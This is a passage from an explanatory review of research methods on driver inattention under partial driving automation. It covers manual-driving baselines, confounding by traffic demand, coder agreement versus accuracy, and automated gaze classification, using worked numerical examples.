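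The difference between the groups is also uncertain, because the team recruited them months apart and did not assign people at random. The collisions still help show what gaze measurements miss. All three drivers crashed after only about two hours with the automation, in a car that monitored their eyes and warned them when they looked away too long.

### When the automation moves into cities

Even in Russell and colleagues' data, some automated driving happened off the highway, and Tesla has since opened its city-street software to all buyers in North America. Nkusi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 28 per cent of vehicles newly registered worldwide in 2024 had partial automation, and they say these systems are beginning to expand into cities. The estimate counts equipped vehicles, so it does not show how much of their automated driving takes place in town.

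The share of automated miles driven on highways affects how well highway results represent automated driving overall. Suppose automation increases the share of time drivers spend looking away by 6 percentage points on highways and 2 points in town. If 90% of automated miles are on highways, the average increase is 5.6 points, close to the highway figure. If half are in town, the average is 4 points, and the highway figure overstates it by 50%.

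Although the increase in looking away is smaller in town, it can cause drivers to miss more additional failures there than on highways. At the invented failure rates used earlier, one per 5,000 miles on highways and one per 200 miles in town, 100,000 miles of driving would include 20 failures on highways or 500 in town. If drivers miss every failure that happens while they are looking away, the extra 6 points on highways would cause them to miss 1.2 more failures, while the extra 2 points in town would cause them to miss 10 more, about eight times as many.

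## Compared with what: the manual-driving baseline

Researchers cannot observe how a driver would have behaved at the same moment without automation, so they compare automated driving with a sample of manual driving, and the result can depend on which sample they choose. In Utah, Cooper and colleagues compared the same automated driving with two kinds of manual driving. Drivers texted and showed signs of fatigue significantly more with automation on than when they had chosen to drive manually, but not significantly more than on days when the researchers had told them to drive manually.

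| Baseline | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| None | How much drivers text or look away with automation on | Whether automation is the reason |
| Manual driving at times the driver chose | How behaviour differs between automated and manual driving in ordinary use | How much of the difference comes from the traffic, the road or the driver's plans |
| The moments just after the driver takes over | How behaviour changes at the switch, on the same road and in the same weather | How the driver behaves in ordinary manual driving |
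| Manual stretches matched to automated ones | The difference that remains at similar times, speeds or places | Whether something the researchers did not match explains it |
| Randomly assigned days without automation | The effect of being free to use automation that day | Whether automation has already changed how people drive manually |

### How easy traffic can look like complacency

Manual driving at times the driver chose is the simplest baseline to collect, because every naturalistic study records some. But drivers do not switch automation on at random. Suppose they use their phones 20 per cent of the time in easy traffic and 5 per cent in hard traffic, whether or not automation is on. They spend half their driving time in easy traffic, and they have automation on for 80 per cent of that time and for 20 per cent of their time in hard traffic.

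| In 100 minutes of driving | Automation on | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Easy traffic | 40 minutes, 8 of them on the phone | 10 minutes, 2 of them on the phone |
| Hard traffic | 10 minutes, 0.5 on the phone | 40 minutes, 2 of them on the phone |
| Total | 50 minutes, 8.5 on the phone (17%) | 50 minutes, 4 on the phone (8%) |

Phone use appears to double with automation, although automation changes nothing. The whole difference comes from driving demand, which affects both the use of automation and the use of phones. Statisticians call this confounding. The size of the false difference is:

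(easy share of automated minutes − easy share of manual minutes) × (phone use in easy traffic − phone use in hard traffic)

Here that is (0.8 − 0.2) × 15, or 9 percentage points.

Real drivers respond to demand in both ways. Morando found in *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation* that where drivers look depends closely on the situation, including whether they are following another car and how light it is. Strayer and colleagues report that drivers in Utah had automation on 73 per cent of the time when coders saw no difficult conditions, 71 per cent when they saw one and 61 per cent when they saw two or more.

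That is a much weaker preference than in the example. If half the driving were at the 73 per cent level and half at the 61 per cent level, with the same phone habits, the false difference would be about 2 points instead of 9. But the Utah measure of demand was crude. It counted traffic moving below 50 mph, bad weather, roadworks, emergency vehicles and other outside events, so a driver merging at full speed or preparing to exit may have been busy in conditions the coders recorded as easy.

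Researchers can remove the distortion by comparing easy minutes with easy minutes and hard minutes with hard minutes. In the example, phone use in easy traffic is 20 per cent with and without automation, so the false difference disappears. This works only if researchers can tell easy traffic from hard. If coders put a fifth of the easy minutes in the hard group and a fifth of the hard minutes in the easy group, a false difference of 6.6 points remains within each group, which is almost three quarters of the original error.

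Confounding by demand usually makes complacency look larger than it is, but it can also make it look smaller. Anderson and colleagues found that on city streets, drivers' longest glances away from the road were longer when the drivers averaged less than 37 mph. If drivers turn automation off in slow traffic and then look at their phones, their manual driving will look unusually inattentive.

Russell and colleagues found that secondary tasks were no more common with automation than without it. Easy traffic is a poor explanation for this finding, because their models adjusted for traffic and any remaining confounding would most likely have created a difference rather than hidden one.

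### One day a week without automation

Cooper and colleagues added the weekly day without automation to deal with this problem. They chose the day at random and told the driver the day before. If its weather was unlike the rest of the week, they moved it. They matched it with a day of similar weather from the same week, when the driver was free to use automation, and coded the interstate commutes from both days.

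Painter's tape covered the part of the monitor that showed whether automation was on, so that coders' expectations would not influence their coding. Coders marked everything else first, then removed the tape and watched again to record the automation status.

The 30 drivers drove for 124 hours with automation, 37 hours manually by choice on the same days, and up to 136 hours manually on days assigned to manual driving. The table gives the average share of driving time for each behaviour. Each p-value is for the comparison with automated driving.

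| Behaviour | Automation on | Manual on assigned days | Manual by choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of fatigue | 1.85% | 1.15% (p = 0.353) | 0.47% (p = 0.016) |
| Texting | 4.69% | 3.83% (p = 0.492) | 2.79% (p = 0.029) |
| Radio or music | 80.3% | 73.9% (p = 0.025) | 69.9% (p < 0.001) |
| Fidgeting, eating and reaching | 6.86% | 8.83% (p = 0.060) | 4.63% (p = 0.026) |
| Phone calls | 10.7% | 13.7% (p = 0.325) | 11.5% (p = 0.927) |
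| All secondary tasks added together | 137% | 132% (p = 0.308) | 118% (p < 0.001) |

The last row exceeds 100 per cent because drivers often did two things at once, usually with the radio on. Radio listening was the only behaviour that rose significantly compared with both baselines, and Cooper and colleagues do not consider it much of a safety concern.

For fatigue, texting, radio and the total, days assigned to manual driving fall between driving with automation by choice and driving manually by choice. Differences in driving demand would produce this pattern, because an assigned day includes both the easy minutes when the driver would have used automation and the hard ones when she would not. Cooper and colleagues conclude that the extra fatigue may come from when drivers choose to use automation rather than from the automation itself.

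The coding rules may also have made manual driving by choice look more attentive. Coders seem to have marked automation as off from the exit sign onward, and they recorded no new tasks once the exit lane's lines became solid. Exit lanes would make up a larger share of the 37 hours than of the 136.

### Comparing whole days

The assigned manual days are a better baseline, but comparing them with automated minutes is still somewhat biased. Random assignment makes the two sets of days alike, but drivers still chose when to switch automation on, so the automated minutes are not typical of a whole day's driving. In the phone example, drivers would be on the phone for 12.5 per cent of an assigned manual day, the average of the rates in easy and hard traffic. Comparing this with the 17 per cent in automated minutes gives a false difference of 4.5 percentage points, half the original error.

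The fair comparison is between whole days. When drivers are free to use automation, they spend half their time at 17 per cent and half at 8 per cent, which averages 12.5 per cent. This matches the assigned day, so the comparison correctly shows no effect.

This comparison is possible for Utah, but only roughly, because the published averages come from a model of whole commutes, not minutes. Automation was on for 77 per cent of the coded video from the free days, so a free day's average is 0.77 times the automated figure plus 0.23 times the figure for manual driving by choice. Texting comes to 4.25 per cent on free days and 3.83 per cent on assigned days. The figures for fatigue are 1.53 and 1.15 per cent respectively, and those for all tasks together are about 133 and 132 per cent.

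The difference in texting between whole days is 0.42 points. Automation was on for 77 per cent of the time, so this corresponds to about 0.55 points per automated minute if automation had no effect on the remaining manual driving. The estimated effect on texting is 1.9 points against manual driving by choice, 0.86 against assigned days and 0.55 in the whole-day comparison.

The radio result also weakens. Drivers listened for 77.9 per cent of the time on free days and 73.9 per cent on assigned days. If the three published averages are equally precise, a 95 per cent interval for this difference runs from just below zero to just over 8 percentage points.

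Demand cannot explain why fidgeting was about 6.3 per cent on free days and 8.8 per cent on assigned days. Either automation made drivers less restless, or being told not to use it made them more restless.

Comparing whole days also accounts for drivers who save tasks for automated stretches. If a driver sends ten messages on every commute but saves nine of them for the automated stretches when she has automation, a comparison of automated with manual minutes would make it appear that automation causes her to text far more, even though she sends ten messages either way. Whether the change in timing matters for safety depends on whether texting is less dangerous while the car holds its lane. Similarly, if a driver switches automation on because she is tired, automation could appear to cause her drowsiness.

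The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety plans to look for both habits in the study it announced in 2025.

### What the Utah study could have missed

The p-values of 0.353 and 0.492 do not rule out an effect of automation on fatigue or texting. The possible size of each effect can be calculated from the published averages and test statistics. For texting, the difference from assigned days is 0.86 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.6 to 2.3. At the upper end, automation would raise texting from 3.8 to 6.2 per cent of driving time, an increase of about 60 per cent. For fatigue, the interval runs from −0.3 to 1.7 points, so automation could have more than doubled it.

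The two kinds of manual driving did not differ significantly in texting (p = 0.352) or fatigue (p = 0.368). For these behaviours, automation differed significantly from one manual baseline but not the other, which alone is weak evidence that the choice of baseline mattered. The evidence is better for fidgeting and for all tasks together, where the two baselines clearly differed.

Researchers need a stricter test to conclude that any difference is negligible. *A Bayesian reference model for visual time-sharing behaviour* (Morando, Victor and Dozza, 2020) describes one. Researchers decide how small a difference would be negligible, and accept "no difference" only if the whole interval lies within that range. If the interval lies partly outside it, they remain undecided. The interval for the Utah result extends to 2.3, so anyone who treats changes in texting of up to 1 point as negligible would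 remain undecided.

The randomization was also imperfect. Drivers used automation in 26 of the 317 videos from days assigned to manual driving, apparently through a misunderstanding, and Cooper and colleagues excluded those videos. If drivers were most likely to forget the instruction on dull commutes, when they would also have texted more, the exclusions made manual driving look too attentive and automation look worse by comparison. The effect is probably small. To close the gap in texting between manual driving and automation, drivers would have had to text for about 14 per cent of the time in the excluded videos, nearly four times the rate in the remaining videos from those days. Keeping all 317 videos and comparing days as assigned would have avoided this possible bias.

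Two sets of values in the published tables look like copying errors. For all tasks combined, the tables give the same test statistic (t = −5.41) for automation against manual driving by choice and for assigned days against manual driving by choice. Judging by the averages, the second statistic should be about +4, which would still be highly significant.

The other, more serious error is that the three statistics for use of the car's built-in screens and controls are identical to those for smartphones. Cooper and colleagues report that this use did not differ significantly between any two conditions. But drivers used the screens and controls for 1.31 per cent of the time with automation, 1.52 per cent on assigned days and 0.85 per cent in manual driving by choice. Combined with the overall test (p = 0.032), these averages suggest that the two kinds of manual driving did differ. Neither error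 affects the results for fatigue or texting.

### Just after the driver takes over

Researchers can also compare the same driver using Autopilot and driving manually a few seconds later, as the MIT study *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* did for 290 non-critical takeovers. With Autopilot on, 22 per cent of glances down or towards the centre of the dashboard lasted more than 2 seconds. ScienceAlert reports that this fell to 4 per cent after drivers took over. Drivers using Autopilot did not make up for the extra glances away by looking at the road for longer in between.

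With this baseline, the driver, car, weather and stretch of road are all the same, and traffic has had little time to change. But drivers take over for a reason, perhaps to change lanes, leave the highway or pass a lorry. These manoeuvres all require looking ahead and checking mirrors, and drivers have probably put their phone down first. A few minutes later, still driving manually, they may pick it up again.

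Drivers are therefore likely to be more attentive just after a takeover than in ordinary manual driving, so the 18-point gap probably overstates Autopilot's effect. If 10 per cent of such glances in ordinary manual driving lasted more than 2 seconds (an invented figure), the real gap would be 12 points.

The moments before a takeover may also be unusual, because a driver who is about to steer may already be watching the road more closely than she was a minute earlier. That would make the measured gap between automated and manual driving too small. Researchers could check by recording for longer before and after the takeover, to see when drivers' glances start to change and how long they take to settle.

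The 290 takeovers show that these drivers changed where they looked when they took control. This is some evidence against the worst kind of complacency, in which a driver resumes steering without paying more attention. The change does not show how much less attentive Autopilot made them in general.

### Matched stretches and other drivers

Matching is a compromise between using whatever manual driving was recorded and telling people when to drive manually. In their study of Tesla owners on city streets, Anderson and colleagues chose 439 stretches with Autopilot on and 332 with it available but off, and matched them on features such as time of day. They set the same speed limits for both groups when approaching a junction, and aimed for an even mix of stretches with and without a car ahead.

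The average look away from the road ahead lasted 0.90 seconds with Autopilot on and 0.70 seconds with it off. Secondary tasks were not detectably more common with Autopilot on, with odds 1.15 times as high (interval 0.85 to 1.55). Drivers may have looked away for longer at a time without doing secondary tasks more often, although the interval includes a 55 per cent increase in the odds.

The automated and manual stretches were not always closely matched. Drivers went straight through a junction in 25 per cent of the automated stretches and 15 per cent of the manual ones. Anderson and colleagues' models of glances adjusted for this difference, but could not adjust for factors the team did not record, such as how tired drivers were or what they meant to do next. The team acknowledges that the study "lacks a true control".

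Some studies compare partial automation with manual driving by different people. Morando and colleagues analysed data recorded in Sweden in 2014 and 2015 from ten Volvo V60s with adaptive cruise control and a lane-keeping aid. They examined 1,770 bouts of "visual time-sharing", in which a driver looks back and forth between the road and something else at least three times. They included only daylight driving on straight roads, above 60 km/h and with no vehicle within 50 metres, so traffic is unlikely to have distorted the comparison much.

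Differences between the drivers could still have distorted the comparison. Seven people supplied the manual bouts and eleven the automated ones, and only two were in both groups. Five of the seven manual drivers were women, while eight of the eleven who used the automation were men. If the men habitually took shorter glances, that could have hidden an effect of automation.

Glances away from the road averaged 0.94 seconds in manual driving and 0.98 seconds with automation, a difference of 0.04 seconds (interval −0.07 to 0.15). Someone who considers 0.2 seconds negligible could treat the two groups' glances as equally long. But the comparison covers only what happened after a bout began, so the averages would be the same even if automation doubled the number of bouts and left each one unchanged.

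*Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet* (2024) compares automated driving in 47 vehicles with "general" driving and reports no sizeable differences. If general driving includes the automated stretches, the comparison understates any difference between automated and manual driving. If automation were on for 40 per cent of general driving, for example, the measured difference would be only 60 per cent of the true one.

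The radio-tuning baseline that Shutko and colleagues used for their Tesla owners has a different weakness. Tuning a radio is itself a distraction, so it is not very reassuring that Autopilot users look away about as much.

### When automation has changed manual driving too

All the baselines described so far, except those that use other drivers, can miss a change in behavior that carries over into manual driving. For example, a driver who learns to answer messages while the car steers may keep answering them when driving manually.

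Suppose drivers who have never had automation use their phones 8 per cent of the time while driving. After a year with it, they use them 14 per cent of the time with automation on and 12 per cent with it off. A study that recorded them only after they had automation would compare the last two figures and report an effect of 2 percentage points. Compared with the original 8 per cent, phone use has risen by 6 points in automated driving and by 4 points in manual driving. The study would miss two thirds of the increase in automated driving and all of the increase in manual driving.

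This error makes complacency look smaller than it is, and neither matching nor randomly assigning days removes it. The Utah drivers were assigned one manual day a week and could use automation on the other days, so any habit they learned had little time to fade. Many studies share the problem. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020) says both Virginia Tech data sets it used recorded manual driving in vehicles equipped with the automation. Its new study will also compare driving with automation on to driving with automation available but off.

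The Utah results are consistent with carry-over but do not establish it. Tasks that need the eyes and hands took up 5 per cent of driving time in the first week, 9 per cent in the second and 15 per cent in the seventh. The trend did not differ detectably between automated and manual driving (p = 0.755). Drivers could have carried habits learned with automation into manual driving, but they could also have grown more comfortable with the cars or forgotten about the cameras.

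A group that drove the same cars for eight weeks with the automation disabled would help separate these explanations. If their phone use rose just as much, automation could not be the main cause. Anderson and colleagues recommend adding cars without automation for a similar reason, and Klauer and colleagues included drivers of such cars in their combined analysis. But people who buy a car without automation may differ from those who buy one with it. Randomly assigning drivers to cars with the automation enabled or disabled would avoid this problem. Researchers could also film people in their old cars before they get the new ones, but the new cars would differ in other ways besides the automation.

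### When there is no manual baseline

Some well-known results, including the MIT analysis that found Autopilot owners "functionally vigilant", come from studies with no manual-driving comparison. Such studies cannot show whether automation made drivers more or less attentive, but they can still support other conclusions.

A study without a manual-driving baseline can still put an upper limit on how much automation increases inattention. If drivers text for 4.7 per cent of the time with automation on, automation cannot have added more than 4.7 percentage points, even if they would never have texted without it. A low level of inattention is therefore informative, but a high level is not, because drivers might have been just as inattentive in manual driving.

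A study without a manual-driving baseline can still compare one version of the automation with another, or follow drivers over time, provided that the roads and drivers stay similar. It can also identify some failures of supervision without any comparison. For example, a driver who looks at a phone for ten seconds on a busy highway is not supervising the car, regardless of how she behaves when driving manually.

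A failure that occurs while automation is in use was not necessarily caused by it. Cooper and colleagues give the example of online videos that show people asleep while their cars drive. Some of these people might also have fallen asleep in manual driving and left the road, in which case the automation may have prevented a crash. Others might have stayed awake if they had needed to steer, or might not have set out so tired in a car without automation. A video of one sleeping driver does not show which of these is true.

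## How reliably video is turned into glances and tasks

Before researchers can compare automated with manual driving, a coder or a program has to label where the driver was looking and what else the driver was doing. If enough of these labels are wrong, the study will give a wrong answer even if its roads and drivers are well matched.

### From a frame of video to a glance

Researchers often mount the camera on the pillar beside the windscreen or below the rear-view mirror, because a camera straight in front of the driver would block the view of the road (Jansen, van der Kint and Hermens, 2020, *Does agreement mean accuracy?*). Filming the driver at an angle makes gaze harder to judge. In one experiment the paper cites, people sitting face to face a metre apart could judge each other's gaze to within about 4 degrees on average. In others, people judging a figure with its head turned or tilted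 exaggerated how far to the side or how far down it was looking, and judged even a level gaze as slightly lowered. A coder who makes the same mistake will mark some looks at the road as looks at the instrument panel.

Researchers also have to list the places a driver can look and decide which count as on-road. Russell and colleagues used 15 codes in the NHTSA study and counted mirrors and side windows as on-road. In a 2017 analysis of crashes and near-crashes, Seppelt and colleagues counted them as off-road. If drivers check their mirrors more often with automation on, they will seem less attentive under the second rule but not under the first.

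The frame rate limits how precisely coders can time a glance. According to *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), driver-facing cameras may record as few as 10 frames a second and rarely exceed 30. At 10 frames a second, the start and end of a glance are each uncertain by up to a tenth of a second. This hardly affects the share of time spent looking away, but it can change whether a glance passes the 2-second threshold that many studies use to define a long one. With one data point per second, as in the Volvo trials, a half-second glance has an even chance of being missed.

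Coders also need a rule for frames in which the eyes are moving between places. They can assign these frames to the place the eyes are going, to the place they have left, or to a separate category. Virginia Tech compared these methods in *Comparing Three Methods of Eye-Glance Transition Coding* (2016). Five trained analysts and an expert coded 90 epochs, a different 30 with each method. Reliability averaged about 88 per cent with all three, and measures such as the average length of a glance away from the road ahead were similar. The choice of method therefore matters little for the results, but it affects how long coding takes, which ranges from 10 to 14 hours per hour of video. At that rate, coding glances alone in the 5.4 hours that Russell and colleagues sampled with both functions on would take 54 to 76 hours.

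Very short glances may be coding errors, so researchers usually set a minimum length. *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (2026), a study of talking to a chatbot while driving, dropped glances shorter than a tenth of a second, citing the international standard for measuring glances. Minimums for other behaviour can be much longer. In Utah, Cooper and colleagues counted a body movement as fidgeting only if it lasted more than 3 seconds. If automation let drivers fidget for longer at a time, this rule would exaggerate the increase in fidgeting, because it leaves out the shorter movements in manual driving.

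### Agreement, kappa and accuracy

Researchers usually check the labels by having two people code the same video and calculating percentage agreement, the share of moments to which both give the same label. According to the 2021 review of driver attention research, agreement for glance coding is typically around 90 per cent.

Percentage agreement between coders can be high simply because drivers look at the road most of the time. Suppose two coders watch the same 100 moments and each marks five as off-road, but only one of those moments is the same. They agree on that moment and on the 91 that both mark as on-road, so their agreement is 92 per cent, even though they disagree on eight of the nine moments that either coder marked as off-road.

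Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each coder had assigned the same number of each label at random. In the example, p_e is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.905, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.16. Kappa is 1 when the coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance.

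The Utah team required a kappa of at least 0.6 on the detailed codes. Kappa rose above 0.9 when they merged the codes by task, because two coders who disagree about how a driver was using a phone may still agree that she was texting. More than one person coded 388 of the 670 videos, and the team averaged the coders' results.

Other teams ask a third person to settle each disagreement. This makes the final agreement perfect by definition, even if the labels are wrong.

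Accuracy is the share of labels that match where the driver was looking. To measure it, researchers need to know where that was, and in a naturalistic study they normally don't. Coders can agree on a wrong label because they see the same misleading picture. If a camera angle makes a look through the right side of the windscreen resemble a look at the right mirror, both coders will probably write "mirror". They may also draw the same wrong conclusion from the traffic. Jansen and colleagues give the example of a cyclist coming up beside a truck as the driver looks right. A coder might assume that the driver is checking the mirror for the cyclist when he is looking at the traffic ahead.

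Fatigue may be even harder to judge than gaze. Jansen and colleagues describe an experiment in which experienced observers watched pairs of clips, one of an alert driver and one of a driver who had reported being sleepy. They picked the sleepy driver correctly 35 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. In two of the four pairs, every observer picked the wrong clip. Four pairs are too few to show how well observers do in general, but the result is a reason for caution about any study that codes yawns and heavy eyelids as fatigue.

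### Known answers from a parked truck

Jansen and colleagues measured accuracy by filming drivers looking at places chosen in advance. They stuck numbered notes at 20 locations in and around the cab of a parked Volvo truck, including the mirrors, windows, speedometer and seats. A short, a medium and a tall driver each looked straight ahead, then at one of the other 19 locations for 2 seconds, then straight ahead again. Ten people at SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, watched the 114 clips and named the location the driver had looked at in each.

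They were right 44 per cent of the time, and the best scored slightly above 50 per cent. Accuracy was close to 90 per cent for the speedometer and the driver's seat, but well below 50 per cent for most locations and almost zero for the mirror that shows the blind spot in front of the truck.

The researchers then simulated the usual practice by repeatedly drawing pairs of coders at random from the ten. The pairs agreed 42.8 per cent of the time, and 36.6 per cent of those agreements were wrong. For nine of the 19 locations, pairs that agreed were more likely to be wrong than right.

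Merging locations into larger groups improved accuracy:

| Grouping | Accuracy | Expected from guessing evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 20 separate locations | 44% | 5% |
| 11 small groups, based on which locations coders confused | 60% | 9% |
| Front, left, right, upper cab and lower cab | 75% | 20% |
| Five groups, based on which locations coders confused | 80% | 20% |
| Left, right and everything else | 82% | 33% |

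Some of the improvement comes from having fewer wrong answers to choose from. The groups based on coders' confusions also have an advantage, because the researchers formed and tested them using the same answers.

None of these groupings separates the road from everything else, the distinction complacency studies use most. The five groups based on confusions even put the centre console together with two parts of the windscreen. The errors for single locations give only a rough idea of how well coders would tell on-road looks from off-road ones. Coders identified looks through the centre and right of the windscreen less than 25 per cent of the time, often mistaking them for looks at the right-hand mirrors. This error is harmless if mirrors count as on-road, as in the NHTSA study, but would exaggerate inattention if they count as off-road. Every clip included a look to somewhere other than straight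 ahead, so the experiment cannot show how often coders would mark a driver who is watching the road as looking away.

The result does not carry over directly to partial automation. A truck has several mirrors close together on the passenger's side, while a car has fewer glance locations for coders to confuse. The clips were in some ways easier to code than video of real driving, since the garage was well lit and the drivers held each look for 2 seconds, but the coders also had no view of the road and no special training. Trained coders working on car video may well do much better, but agreement scores alone cannot show this.

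People are more accurate when they don't have to infer gaze from a face. *eyeNotate*, a study outside driving, tested a tool for labelling recordings from eye-tracking glasses. Three trained annotators matched the reference labels about 95 per cent of the time, with a kappa of at least 0.9. The researchers checked cases where all three annotators disagreed with the reference labels and found 14 errors in those labels.

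### A 10-point difference that shrinks to 7.5

To see how coding errors affect a comparison, suppose drivers really look away from the road 10 per cent of the time without automation and 20 per cent with it. Suppose also that coders catch 80 per cent of the moments when drivers look away and wrongly mark 5 per cent of the remaining moments as looking away.

| | Without automation | With automation |
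|---|---|---|
| True off-road time | 10% | 20% |
| Off-road moments that coders catch | 8% | 16% |
| On-road moments that coders mark as off-road | 4.5% | 4% |
| Reported off-road time | 12.5% | 20% |

The reported figure with automation happens to be exactly right, but the difference has shrunk from 10 points to 7.5. In general:

reported difference = true difference × (share of off-road moments caught − share of on-road moments mislabelled)

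Here that is 10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5. The ratio also shrinks, from 2 to 1.6, because false off-road labels add a similar amount to both figures.

Two coders who made these errors independently would agree on about 88 per cent of moments in manual driving. Virginia Tech's analysts reached the same figure, but they were choosing among more locations, so the two are not strictly comparable. Coding errors can therefore hide a quarter of the effect even when agreement is this high. The coders' kappa would be 0.46 in manual driving and 0.56 with automation, even though they are equally skilled in both, because kappa depends on how common the behaviour is as well as on the quality of the coding.

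Researchers who know the detection rate and the false-label rate can correct the reported share by subtracting the false-label rate and dividing by the difference between the two rates. For manual driving, this gives (12.5 − 5) / 0.75, or 10 per cent. The rates would have to come from a test with known answers, preferably using the study's own cameras, cars and coders.

Coding errors that occur at the same rate in both modes make complacency look smaller than it is. Except by chance, they cannot create a difference where there is none.

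### Errors that differ between modes

Coders may make more mistakes in one mode than in the other, because drivers sit and move differently when they are not steering. Suppose drivers look away from the road 10 per cent of the time in both modes, and coders miss 20 per cent of those off-road moments in both. Coders also mislabel 5 per cent of on-road moments as off-road without automation, but 10 per cent with it, because drivers then rest their hands in their laps and lower their heads a little. The reported share of time spent looking away is then 12.5 per cent without automation and 17 per cent with it, and the 4.5-point difference comes entirely from coding errors.

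Posture can also hide a real effect. If drivers lean back with automation on and look down by moving only their eyes, coders might catch 60 per cent of the off-road moments instead of 80. A true increase from 10 to 20 per cent would then appear as an increase from 12.5 to 16 per cent.

Posture may affect how accurately coders identify glances. In Jansen and colleagues' study, coders were accurate on looks at the centre console only for the tall driver, who had to tilt his head further down to see it. Drivers who slide down in the seat while the car steers may not need to tilt their heads as far, so coders may miss more of these glances. None of the studies described here measured whether coding errors differed between automated and manual driving.

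Drivers look at the road most of the time, so a small change in how often on-road moments are mislabelled as off-road can greatly distort the reported off-road time. When true off-road time is 10 per cent, mislabelling an extra 1 per cent of on-road moments adds 0.9 percentage points to the reported figure, while missing an extra 1 per cent of off-road moments subtracts only 0.1.

Coders' expectations can have the same effect as posture. A coder who believes that automation makes people careless may be more likely to mark unclear frames as off-road when automation is on. If this raised the share of on-road moments mislabelled as off-road from 5 to 7 per cent, it would add 1.8 percentage points to the off-road figure for automated driving in the same example.

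In Utah, painter's tape over the automation icons stopped coders from seeing the mode on the screen while they marked the driver's behaviour. Cooper and colleagues also removed the condition from file names and other data until each participant's record was complete. But the coders could still see the driver's hands, so they could guess that the automation was on when someone travelled along an interstate without touching the wheel. They could probably also see drivers pressing the controls that switch the automation on, since they used these presses on the second viewing to confirm its status.

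The tape therefore reduced the risk of bias but did not eliminate it. A simple test would be to ask coders, while the tape is still in place, whether they think the automation is on. If they guessed no better than chance, expectations about the mode could hardly have influenced their coding.

Russell and colleagues describe other precautions, such as limiting coders' shifts to six hours to keep them alert. Their coders had to identify improper use of the automation, so they must have known whether it was on for at least that part. If the coders' expectations influenced their other labels, the bias probably made drivers look less attentive with automation on, so it would not explain why the study found no increase in secondary tasks.

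### Software in place of coders

Software can label far more video than people can, and it does so without a human coder's expectations about complacency. It still makes errors, and these can also depend on the driver's posture.

Some programs infer gaze from the position of the head, which is easier to track than the eyes. *Investigating the correspondence between driver head position and glance location* (Lee, 2018) used video of 22 people driving around Blacksburg, Virginia. The best program distinguished looks at the road from looks at the centre of the dashboard with 83 per cent accuracy. About 95 per cent of those looks were at the road, so a program that always output "road" would have been that accurate on the unbalanced data, with a kappa of zero. The study therefore also reported kappa and used data with equal numbers of each kind of look.

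Head position is a particularly poor guide to glances at the instrument panel. Lee's team cites a simulator study in which drivers turned their heads for at most 65 per cent of these glances, compared with at least 93 per cent of glances at the centre of the dashboard. If automation makes drivers check the instrument panel more often, a program that relies on head position will miss much of the increase.

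Programs that analyse the eyes and face usually learn from video that people have labelled, so they can also learn the labellers' mistakes. In *Driver Glance Classification In-the-wild*, Banerjee, Joshi and colleagues (2020) trained a program to sort glances into six areas, such as the road, the instrument cluster and the rear-view mirror, partly using MIT's recordings of drivers switching Autopilot off. They found that accuracy could fall considerably when they trained a program on one set of recordings and tested it on another with a different camera type, camera position or car. If a carmaker moves the driver camera in a new model, drivers could therefore appear more or less attentive only because the software classifies their glances differently.

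Banerjee and colleagues also removed frames in which the software could not find a face. This is common and often unavoidable, but the software is probably most likely to miss a driver's face when the driver bends towards a phone or turns to a passenger. If so, discarding these frames makes drivers look more attentive than they were, and the error is larger in whichever driving mode they bend or turn away more often.

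Training a program separately for each driver can help. In *Gaze Zone Classification for Driving Studies Using YOLOv8 Image Classification* (2024), a freely available program recognized up to 12 gaze zones almost perfectly, but only when the researchers had trained it on the same driver in similar conditions, for example with the same sunglasses. They did not test it in everyday driving. To train such a program, researchers could record each participant looking at a series of known places in the parked car before a study begins. This would take little time, and they could also use the recordings to test human coders.

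Newer systems try to identify the object a driver is looking at. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding*, combined a camera facing the driver with one facing the road. Their system identified the right target 96 per cent of the time in a laboratory test using pictures of streets. When the team calibrated it separately for each recording of real driving, it was right for 80 per cent of looks at objects relevant to driving and 86 per cent of looks at the road itself. Some errors would not matter for measuring complacency, because a driver who looks at the car ahead is watching the road even if the system labels the target as road surface.

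The reference gaze positions in those recordings came from eye-tracking glasses, which can also be wrong. Engel and Flohr (2026), in *From Laboratory to Road*, asked a driver to stare at other cars' licence plates and say aloud which car they were looking at. Across 41 scenes, the glasses were off by 4.58 degrees on average, which at 50 metres is about 4 metres, roughly the width of a lane. A correction based on indoor recordings reduced the error to 1.10 degrees. The test involved only one driver, and the size of the correction needed varied between sessions.

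An error of 4 or 5 degrees rarely matters for telling whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone in her lap. It matters more for distinguishing glances at the road from glances at the top of the instrument panel, which is close to the road in her view, and for telling which vehicle she is watching.

Recognizing secondary tasks is a separate problem. In *Vision-language Models for Driver Monitoring Systems*, Lerch, Mulugurthi and colleagues (2026) tested three AI models that describe images in words. None could reliably describe the details of what drivers were doing. Training one model on detailed descriptions of driver behaviour improved its performance, and the improvement carried over to a second set of recordings. Other models may do better, but researchers would still need to check whether errors were equally common with automation on and off.

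### Longer windows find more tasks

Even coders who made no mistakes would report different figures if they used different definitions. Russell and colleagues found a secondary task in 62 per cent of their 15-second epochs, but in only 53 per cent when they shortened the window to 6 seconds, a difference of about 1 percentage point per second. Extrapolating at that rate to a single instant suggests that drivers were doing a secondary task at most about 47 per cent of the time.

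Using the same window for both modes does not always make the comparison fair. A long window inflates the figure more when tasks are short and frequent than when they are long and rare. As long as the tasks are far enough apart that no window includes two of them:

share of windows with a task = number of tasks × (task length + window length) / total time

Suppose a driver does 12 tasks of 5 seconds each in ten minutes of manual driving. With automation, she does four tasks of 30 seconds each.

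| | Manual | Automation on |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on tasks | 10% | 20% |
| 6-second windows with a task | 22% | 24% |
| 15-second windows with a task | 40% | 30% |

A driver could spend twice as much time on secondary tasks with automation, yet a study with 15-second windows could find them less common. This could partly explain why Russell and colleagues found no increase in secondary tasks, but the published figures do not show how long the tasks lasted.

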